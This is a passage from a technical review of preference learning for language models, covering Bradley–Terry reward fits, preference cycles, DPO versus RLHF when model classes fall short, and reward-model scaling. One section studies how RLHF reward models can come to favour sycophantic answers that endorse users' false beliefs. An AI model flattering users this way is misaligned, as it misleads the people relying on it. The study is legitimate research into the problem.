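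The restriction to pairs that occur in the data matters because a response typically appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. By contrast, 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, took part in more than 26,000 comparisons each on average. If no response appears twice, the comparisons form no loops, and some set of scores matches the preference probabilities perfectly, whatever they are. The formula then has consequences only because a neural network gives similar scores to similar responses, which links pairs with no response in common. InstructGPT's rankings also hide violations, because a contractor who must put nine responses in order cannot report a cycle, and most prompts had only one labeller.

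### What the fit recovers when no score is right

Maximum likelihood still returns an answer when the formula is false. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant and a weighted sum over pairs:

$$\mathcal L(r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{x,\{y,y'\}} w(x,\{y,y'\})\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the share of comparisons that fall on a pair, $p$ is the true chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the KL divergence compares two coins with those chances of heads. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with closeness measured mostly on the pairs that annotators saw most often. Statisticians call this a projection. (DPO makes a further projection when the policy class is too small.)

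To check this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that broke the formula but had a known projection. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards approached that projection just as they did when the formula was true. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 when the preferences followed the formula. More data cannot remove the part of this error that comes from assuming the formula. The simulation confirms the mechanism, but the researchers chose how far the preferences departed from the formula.

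In the smallest interesting case, three annotators rank three responses. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same percentages to show the conflict with the Bradley–Terry formula. The log-odds around the loop sum to $3\log 2$, about 2.1, but the formula equates log-odds with differences between scores, which sum to zero around any loop.

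If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. This fit predicts 50% where the true rate is 67%, which adds 0.057 nats to the loss per comparison (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Equal rewards give no reason to change the policy, which is defensible when the annotators are deadlocked.

Unequal counts produce something worse. The table shows the fit when one pair receives only a tenth of the comparisons.

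| Share of comparisons on A–B, B–C, C–A | Fitted ranking | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | All tied | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | A, B, C | 0.73 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | B, C, A | 0.73 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | C, A, B | 0.73 |

In the second row, the model predicts that 68% of people prefer A to C, although 67% actually prefer C to A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A relative to C by about 1,500. The annotators' opinions are the same in all four rows, so the apparent winner depends only on which pairs the developer chose to show them.

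Comparing every pair equally often does not guarantee that the majority's choice ranks first, even when majority preferences contain no cycle. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. With equal counts, the model therefore ranks responses by average win rate. This matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Dong and colleagues attribute this connection to earlier work.

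Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. But all five prefer B to C, so B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. The fitted reward places B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Whether it is a mistake to rank B above A depends on what the developer wants, since most annotators rank A first but the rest rank it last, while nobody ranks B last.

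### A fitted reward with the opposite sign

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when a reward model comes to favour answers that endorse a user's false belief. They measure annotators' bias as the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This number equals the difference in mean fitted reward between the two groups of answers if Bradley–Terry holds, but they prove with a four-response example that the two numbers can have opposite signs when it doesn't.

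Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The model writes a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Annotators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a strong cycle. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are 0.066 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

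The sign reverses because the fitted reward follows win rates, while the average log-odds is positive because of a single lopsided pair, b against d. Weighted by how often the model writes each response, annotators choose the agreeing answer in only 48% of the mixed comparisons. Measured by votes, the fitted reward therefore has the right sign. But a developer who computed the bias from the log-odds and trusted the theorem would expect this reward model to encourage sycophancy, when it would slightly discourage it.

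Shapira and colleagues also prove a condition under which such a reversal is impossible. If the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, a log-odds bias of 0.316 keeps its sign as long as the fitted probabilities are off by less than 2.8 percentage points on average. In the four-response example, they are off by about 17 points. The guarantee therefore covers a large annotator bias when the misfit is modest, but it is of little use for a small bias.

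### How often real preferences break the formula

People who want to replace Bradley–Terry usually cite experiments on human choice, such as those psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add that reward models in practice predict only about 70% of labels correctly. That accuracy is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would be right only 70% of the time.

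The clearest demonstrations of cycles use data built to contain them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for triples in which A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A when the criterion changes again. The four test sets they made have 216 to 363 items each. A Bradley–Terry model scored between 50% and 63% on them, and a model that can represent cycles scored 100%.

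Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, but a scalar reward can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 67%. Three of the four scores are about 62%, close to that ceiling. The construction also changes the criterion from pair to pair without telling the model. If the prompt stated which criterion applied, there would be no cycle. Zhang and colleagues do give examples from UltraFeedback in which cycles appear with no change of criterion, but they don't say how common these are.

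Cycles are hard to interpret because noise produces them too. A judge who flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples. If three responses are spaced one reward point apart, and a different annotator judges each pair exactly as Bradley–Terry supposes, 13% of triples are still cyclic. A raw rate of 10% or 15%, from people or from AI judges, would therefore not refute the formula. Under the formula, though, votes on any three responses should run A over B over C over A exactly as often as they run the other way. If one of the three annotators above is drawn at random for each pair, one direction is eight times as common as the other. Testing for this difference requires many votes on all three pairs of the same triple, which ordinary preference datasets don't have.

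Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into one part caused by features too coarse to tell responses apart and another caused by preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. They prove that cycles in the preferences put a lower bound on the second part. For the three-annotator cycle, this bound is 0.018 nats per comparison, a third of the actual excess loss. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the second part grew as the features became finer, because coarse features had masked some of the disagreement by treating different responses as the same. The same decomposition applies to DPO.

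Dong and colleagues also cite a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. But a single cycle among thousands of responses may do almost no harm. The harm depends on how many comparisons involve cycles and how lopsided those comparisons are. None of these works gives a rate of cycles for ordinary RLHF labels, so it is hard to say how wrong the formula is for them.

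### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the formula can be useful even if it is false. Developers use a reward model to find good responses, so it only has to rank them correctly. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the pick the same, so the probabilities could be quite wrong without affecting the outcome.

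This addresses the worry about the logistic curve well, but it helps less with the KL-penalized objective, whose best policy depends steeply on the size of each reward gap. The developer can double $\beta$ to compensate if every gap doubles, but no value of $\beta$ corrects the policy if only some gaps grow.

The order-consistency defence of Bradley–Terry also assumes that a true reward exists and that annotators usually identify which response has the higher reward. For the three annotators whose preferences form a cycle, there is no correct order to recover. The defence therefore holds when the formula converts reward differences into the wrong probabilities, but not when no single reward can represent the preferences.

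Since only the order matters on this view, Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method. They train an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, then use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. With unlimited data, this score is $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the log-odds of a response's average win rate, so it ranks responses much as the Borda count does.

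The comparison between Bradley–Terry reward models and classifiers covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A gold reward model supplied the labels, and each trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers did better overall and held up better as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

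The simulated annotators chose correctly with probability $\sigma(b\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in gold reward and $b$ sets the noise level. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rescaled reward, so the experiment doesn't show how either method performs when the formula fails, as it does when preferences form cycles. It does show that the choice of loss matters even when the formula is true. The classifiers performed better on data that satisfied the competing method's assumption exactly, presumably because they learned more efficiently from noisy labels.

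### Preference models without a score

The main alternative to Bradley–Terry is a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that people prefer one to the other. It doesn't assign each response a score, so its estimates for different pairs need not be consistent with one another. The simplest version processes both responses together, which is slow when there are many candidates because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

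Zhang and colleagues avoid this cost by giving each response a vector $v$ instead of a number. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring $y_i$ to $y_j$ are

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \langle R\,v_i, v_j\rangle, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $R$ rotates a vector by 90 degrees, so the score depends on the angle from one response's vector to the other's. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 0.8, reproduce the three-annotator cycle. If all vectors have the form $(r, 1)$, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With enough dimensions, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a finite set of responses.

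Without a score to maximize, training needs another goal. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each is rewarded for winning the comparison, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own answers. If the penalty is negligible, the resulting policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. For the three-annotator cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time, regardless of which pairs the annotators saw most often, provided the preference model is accurate. For the five annotators, it always answers A, whereas Bradley–Terry favours B.

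Ye and colleagues prove that a policy can approach this equilibrium at a known rate as comparisons accumulate, so learning from preferences can have a guarantee without Bradley–Terry. The proof still relies on other demanding assumptions. The model class must contain the true preference function, and if the dataset is fixed, it must also have good coverage.

The measured gains from pairwise models don't clearly come from handling cyclic preferences. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with one answer marked as better. On reasoning, the pairwise model scored 80.7% against the Bradley–Terry model's 74.2% when both were built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and 94.8% against 87.8% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the other three categories, the two methods were within two points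 of each other. Cyclic preferences are unlikely on reasoning questions because those questions have right answers. The pairwise model probably does better there just because seeing two solutions side by side makes errors easier to spot.

Zhang and colleagues' vector model, which processes each response separately, also improved on Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. The score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with the small Gemma, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger Llama. The vector model's scores are the best from four vector sizes, chosen using RewardBench itself.

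The results are more mixed once a policy trains on these preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with two self-play methods and measured how often GPT-4-turbo preferred its answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. In all 12 comparisons, the general preference model gave a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Policies trained with the general model also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969, and their length-corrected win rate was lower in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may cover more of what a prompt asks for, but the same numbers would result if the general model had simply learned that GPT-4-turbo favors longer answers.

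Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that Zhang and colleagues' model cannot represent together with a response that beats every member of it. Their hybrid model brings back the score by adding an ordinary reward gap to the cyclic term, so a clearly superior answer can score highly while the others form a cycle. It improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 1.23% with the small Gemma. A policy trained on the hybrid, using a method that starts from the plain reward and gradually adds the cyclic part, reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0. This was higher than the win rates of policies trained on either of the earlier preference models with an older self-play method. Because both the training method and the preference model differ, the comparison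 does not show how much of the gain comes from representing cycles.

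## Model classes that contain the true reward and the best policy

Even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a network may be unable to represent the scores behind them. The theory of two-stage RLHF rules this out by assuming that the reward class, the set of reward functions the reward model can express, contains the true reward $r^*$. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy $\pi^*$. DPO trains only one network, so its policy class must both represent the true reward and contain the best policy.

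This assumption is still routine. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that ratings can speed up DPO-style learning. They assume that the policy class contains the closed-form optimum for every bounded reward, and they call this assumption standard. Taken literally, it is false for any language model, because a prompt has far more possible answers than the network has weights, so training cannot set each answer's probability separately. A network might still approximate the optimum closely enough. The effect of the remaining error depends on whether the reward class or the policy class falls short, and on the training method.

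### Which method wins when a class falls short

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization, so that only the limits of the two model classes matter. They judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. They also consider online DPO, which collects labels on pairs of responses from the current policy instead of using a fixed dataset.

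| Reward class contains $r^*$ | Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO and online DPO can miss it |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF can miss it |
| No | No | RLHF and DPO tie if their classes match, and online DPO can beat both; otherwise either can win |

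When the model classes contain the true reward and the best policy, online DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so online DPO can only change how training reaches it. With suitable sampling of pairs, online DPO's gradient approximates that of the true objective, but the error grows with the range of the rewards. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, online DPO fell further behind RLHF when the scale of the rewards was raised from 0.4 to 4.

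When the policy class is limited, DPO can do worse than RLHF even on a single prompt with three possible responses. Suppose two responses have a true reward of 1 and the third has a reward of 0. The policy starts out uniform, and its features force the third response's probability to be the geometric mean of the other two, so it can make the bad response rare only by making one of the good responses even rarer. RLHF learns the true reward and, with $\beta = 0.1$, puts nearly all the probability on one good response. This gives a value of 0.89, against 0.96 for an unrestricted policy. DPO fits the preference probabilities for all three pairs. Favouring the first response over the third would improve the fit on one pair and worsen it on another by the same amount, so DPO stays at the uniform policy, with a value of 0.67. Online DPO can get stuck at the same point.

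If the policy is instead unrestricted but the reward model must score the third response at the average of the other two, the best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses. The uniform policy is then already optimal for RLHF, while DPO reaches 0.96.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had earlier judged DPO more favourably in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. In their bounds for linear rewards, a true reward outside the class adds a constant error to RLHF, while the matching term for DPO is multiplied by $\beta$, so they conclude that a developer can shrink it by lowering $\beta$. The dataset has to grow at the same time, because DPO's sampling error is of order $d/(\beta n)$. The three-response example shows that lowering $\beta$ cannot work for every policy class, since DPO returns the uniform policy there at every $\beta$ and loses a third of the reward.

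When the reward class lacks the true reward and the policy class lacks the best policy, but both can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO make the same projection and reach the same policy. Online DPO can do better because its fit gives more weight to pairs that the current policy produces. In another of the three-response examples, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the policy class also limits how far the odds between the first two responses can move. DPO and RLHF reach an average reward of only 15.8, because they also fit comparisons between the second and third responses, and the policy can express that the second is better than the third only by making the first less likely. As online DPO makes the first response more likely, those comparisons become rare, and the average reward reaches 21.0, the best the policy class allows.

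If the classes differ, Shi and colleagues construct cases in which each method wins, including cases where the winner has the smaller class. These cases show only that such outcomes are possible, and the gaps can be tiny. In the case where RLHF loses despite its richer reward class, both policies have values of about 0.89, and they differ by about 0.000005.

The experiments tested these cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using a separate model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. Freezing the first half of its layers weakened the policy, and training only the last block and output layer weakened the reward model. RLHF did better with a weakened policy and a perfect reward. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was too. The results match the theory, but the experimental design made that likely. With a perfect reward,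 RLHF had nothing to learn from preferences. With a weakened reward model, RLHF relied on what that model had learned from a fixed dataset, while online DPO received fresh labels on its own responses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of limited capacity and limited data.

Shi and colleagues also point to larger experiments by others. RLHF beat DPO on the Tulu 2 models when it had a good reward model, and DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was fairly weak. These results are consistent with their argument, but the experiments were not designed to vary what the networks could represent.

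### Why the policy has the harder target

The policy class seems the likelier of the two to fall short, even when both networks have the same size. A reward model takes a finished response and returns one number. A policy picks one token at a time, and the right probability for each token depends on everything that could follow it. Writing $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the best policy satisfies

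$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\beta\big)$$

For the last token of a response, $q^*$ is simply the true reward. For an earlier token, it is a kind of average over the next token $s$:

$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\big(q^*(s \mid x, y_{\le t})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

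Suppose one opening word leads to an answer with reward 3 in 10% of the reference policy's continuations and reward 0 in the rest, while another opening word always leads to reward 1. With $\beta = 1$, the first word has a value of 1.07 and the second a value of 1. If the reference policy reached the reward-3 answer only 1% of the time after the first word, that word's value would fall to 0.17. The reward model would not need to change, because the true reward of every answer is the same, but the best policy would now mostly avoid a word it previously favoured.

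Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same scale. They suggest this is why developers can get acceptable results from a small reward model but not from a small policy. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a stronger version of the argument, using simple checks that an answer either passes or fails. It notes that for some ordinary language models and simple checks, no token-by-token model can match the original model's distribution restricted to passing answers. A finished answer may be easy to check even when it is very hard to estimate, from the first few words, how many continuations would pass.

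RLHF also faces this difficulty, since its policy must write one token at a time too. But it learns the reward before the policy's limits matter, and can then search for the best policy within those limits. DPO learns the reward through the policy, so the policy's limits distort what DPO learns from the comparisons.

### The cost in data

A harder target may also take more comparisons to learn, even if the network can represent it. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight and drives most weights to zero. In DPO, the first token's target also includes the value of the possible second tokens, and adding that value makes nearly all $d$ weights matter. The average squared errors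 in the predicted reward gap are then

$$\text{reward learning: } \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{DPO: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

The reward-learning bound is an upper limit, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and the DPO bound is a lower limit. With 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, the expression for reward learning is 0.09 and the one for DPO is 0.41.

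DPO's lower bound falls faster than RLHF's upper bound as data accumulate. At these sizes the two cross at about 200,000 comparisons, after which the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF. The guarantee on the quality of RLHF's final policy is weaker, so for that measure the bounds cross at about 15,000 comparisons if the factors that depend on the data are equal. The advantage also depends on the $\ell_1$ penalty. Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model by plain maximum likelihood, for which Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound of order $d/n$, no better than DPO's lower bound.

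The experiment is more encouraging for reward learning because it shows an advantage without relying on sparsity. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with DPO and once as a reward model with a linear output layer. For labels of both overall quality and safety, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Both versions fitted at least 85% of their training pairs, so a failure to train doesn't explain the gap. The experiment doesn't establish whether the gap comes from the structure in the proof or from some other difference between the two ways of computing a score from a network.

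### A policy that gets worse on perfect data

In the examples so far, DPO with a limited policy class improves the policy too little or not at all. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also produce a policy worse than the one it started from. They prove that DPO makes the same count-weighted projection as a Bradley–Terry fit, but onto the implicit rewards that the policy class can express.

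In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \;\propto\; \big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. A negative $\theta$ favours the second response, which is the best one. No value of $\theta$ can raise both the first and second responses above the third. If $u = \beta\theta$ and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, the DPO loss is smallest where

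$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2u)\big] - n_{23}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-u)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(u)\big] = 0$$

Each bracket is the difference between the true and predicted probability of a preference. The pair of the first and third responses pulls $u$ up, because the first is better than the third and the policy can represent this only with a positive $\theta$. The other two pairs pull $u$ down. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$.

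| Training | $\theta$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, $n_{12}=5$, $n_{23}=5$, $n_{13}=50$ | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, ten comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 20%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO favours the second-best response and makes the best one the least likely. A larger $\beta$ reduces the damage but doesn't reverse it. At $\beta = 4$, $\theta$ is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.97. The sign of $\theta$ changes when comparisons of the first and third responses become about 3.7 times as common as those of each of the other two pairs. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't change these solutions, because they already use the exact preference probabilities. The starting policy gives each response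 a third of the time, so none of them is rare either.

Balancing the counts helps here, but it does not always help. If the policy starts at $\theta = 2$, where it gives the second response less than 2% of the time, the same balanced comparisons lower $\theta$ to 1.57 and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. A small increase in $\theta$ would have raised the reward. In real datasets, most responses appear in only one comparison, so the counts are about as unbalanced as they can be.

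The conflict arises because the example has only one parameter for three responses. A large network could probably raise the probability of both good responses at once. The example proves that clean preference data do not guarantee improvement, but it gives little evidence of how often DPO makes a large model worse.

### Letting part of the reward go unexpressed

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues first work out which parts of the reward RLHF would ignore. When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy moves only a little from its starting weights $\theta_0$, the RLHF solution is approximately

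$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger} A\, r^*$$

The matrix $A$ contains the derivative of each response's probability with respect to the weights. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes as the weights change, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. If a vector $\delta$ satisfies $A\delta = 0$, adding it to the reward does not change the solution.

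Their method, AuxDPO, gives every response in the data its own adjustable offset, adds the offset to the implicit reward in the DPO loss, and penalizes offsets for which $A\delta$ is not zero. The offsets can then account for preferences the policy cannot act on. In the three-response example, they become 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which accounts for the third response being worse than the other two. Only the gap between the first and second responses remains, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives $\theta = -0.5$ regardless of the pair counts. The average reward rises to 1.20, below RLHF's 1.42, because the approximation behind AuxDPO is exact only in the limit of large $\beta$.

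Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback or on part of the test benchmark, then measured how often each model gave a preferred answer a higher probability than a rejected one. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. AuxDPO improved this measure more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on UltraFeedback. Training on part of MMLU-Pro instead raised its accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

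These gains are substantial, and there is some evidence that they come from limited capacity. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block or a small set of added weights. The pattern across model sizes is weaker. AuxDPO's lead over DPO, measured as a percentage change from the base model's accuracy, was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama than for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen in three of the four settings (for example, 18 points against 27 on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback) and about the same in the fourth.

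However, the theory doesn't fully explain why AuxDPO helps when all the weights of a large model are free to change. Such a model has billions of weights but is trained on fewer than a million responses. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, as one would expect with so many weights, then $A\delta = 0$ only when every offset is zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this outcome by checking the constraint only batch by batch, penalizing violations instead of forbidding them, and keeping the size of the offsets above zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from an effect such as regularization, in which the offsets absorb labels that the policy would otherwise memorize. The language-model experiments also have no RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether AuxDPO comes closer to the policy that RLHF would find.

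### Whether large models still fall short

Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters do not show how much misspecification remains in the largest ones. *WorldPM* (2025) covers the widest range of sizes, with preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million examples from public forums. The models became steadily better at spotting deceptive features of an answer as model size and data increased. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved. Accuracy on subjective preferences, which came from a limited number of people or AI judges, showed no trend with scale.

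The results on questions with definite answers suggest that the small models lacked something the large ones have. A reward model cannot score a chemistry answer correctly if it cannot follow the chemistry, however many comparisons it is trained on. The flat curves for subjective preferences are harder to interpret. The models may already predict these labels as well as anyone could, given how much people disagree. Or they may all miss the same thing, for instance because the forum users and the people who produced the test labels have different tastes.

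Neither accuracy on held-out pairs (those not used in training) nor the loss is enough to distinguish between these explanations. Pukdee and colleagues decompose the loss into a constant set by people's disagreement and the model's own misfit, but a dataset with one label per pair is only enough to estimate their sum. Suppose people split 73 to 27 on every pair and a perfect reward model predicts exactly that split. Its accuracy is 73% and its loss is 0.58. A poor reward model would have the same accuracy and loss if people were unanimous on every pair and the model always gave its favoured response a 73% probability but favoured the right one only 73% of the time.

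A second label on each pair would distinguish these two situations, since two annotators would agree 61% of the time in the first and always in the second. But a known agreement rate doesn't determine the highest accuracy a model could reach. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is consistent with an 84 to 16 split on every pair, in which case a perfect model would predict 84% of their labels. It is equally consistent with unanimous labels on some pairs and even splits on the rest, in which case a perfect model would predict only 73%. A reward model with 75% accuracy could thus be near its ceiling or nine points below it, and accuracy above the agreement rate does not indicate an error. Narrowing the range of possible ceilings requires several labels per pair, enough to show how the splits vary.

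A simulation can avoid the problem because the experimenter controls the label noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher gold reward is always labeled as preferred, so annotator disagreement cannot account for any remaining error.

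They found that the gold reward a policy gains from the learned reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, if the policy has enough room to move away from the reference policy. This form fitted the results well at all three sizes. Theory also supports it. In a simplified model where the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, no learner can exceed this order of growth, however large its network. At this rate, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 11%. A curve that flattens as data accumulate is therefore weak evidence that the reward class lacks the true reward. But growth this slow is also hard to distinguish from a plateau, so a limit set by the smaller networks' capacity could easily go unnoticed.

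## Reward models with fixed features

The rewards a model can represent depend on whether training can change its features. In the linear theory, the features $\phi(x,y)$, which are the network's final hidden vector, stay frozen, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ of the last layer, or head. Developers usually also train the backbone, which is the rest of the network, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this for InstructGPT.

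Newer theory often keeps this simplification. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyze the policy during gradient training instead of assuming a perfect optimum, but they still assume a fixed feature map and a true reward that is linear in it. They also assume that the feature vectors of all responses to a prompt are linearly independent. This is possible only if a prompt has no more responses than each vector has entries, which is a few thousand for a typical model.

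### What breaks when the features move

The reward is $\langle \theta, \phi_w(x,y)\rangle$, where $w$ denotes the weights below the head. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ in the estimation bound averages products of feature differences, so it changes whenever $w$ changes. A developer could compute it from the starting features, but the fitted head uses the final features, which depend on the labels. The proof needs features that do not depend on the labels, because only then does the label noise average out as comparisons accumulate. Training the features on the labels can align them with the noise.

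In the extreme case, the labels are coin flips, and the network memorizes them by building one feature that is higher for the preferred response in every comparison. The head then needs only one weight. With $d = 1$, 100,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root in the bound is 0.006, even though the model has learned only noise. Counting all two billion trained weights instead gives a square root of 141, which is too large, and neither count measures how much freedom training has to fit the labels.

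Training the features can also make the scores depend on the run. With fixed features, the loss is convex in $\theta$, and a small penalty on the size of $\theta$ gives it one minimum, so every run that converges produces the same scores. Now suppose the features are trainable and the preferred answer in every training pair is both correct and longer. If the model gives $a$ points for correctness and $b$ for length, any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 2 fit the data equally well. When a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, a model with $a=2$ and $b=0$ predicts that 88% of people prefer the correct answer, and a model with $a=0.5$ and $b=1.5$ predicts 27%.

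### The near-linear view of fine-tuning

There is a partial defence. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly from their starting values $w_0$, a first-order expansion may describe the trained model well (here $w$ includes the head):

$$r_w(x,y) \;\approx\; r_{w_0}(x,y) + \big\langle \nabla_w r_{w_0}(x,y),\; w - w_0 \big\rangle$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each weight. It depends only on the starting network, so it is a fixed feature vector, and the change in weights serves as $\theta$. The vector has one entry per trained weight, but that number matters less than the neural tangent kernel, the table of inner products between examples' gradients. If a few directions dominate the kernel, the effective dimension is small and a version of the linear theory still applies.

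Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning is near-linear for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They used 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per class, and added prompts that turned each task into filling in a blank. Training was consistently near-linear on 8 of the 14. The thresholds were lenient, because the linearized model only had to recover half the improvement from fine-tuning. Without prompts, the kernel method fell up to 16 points short of fine-tuning on tasks where it had come within 3 points with them.

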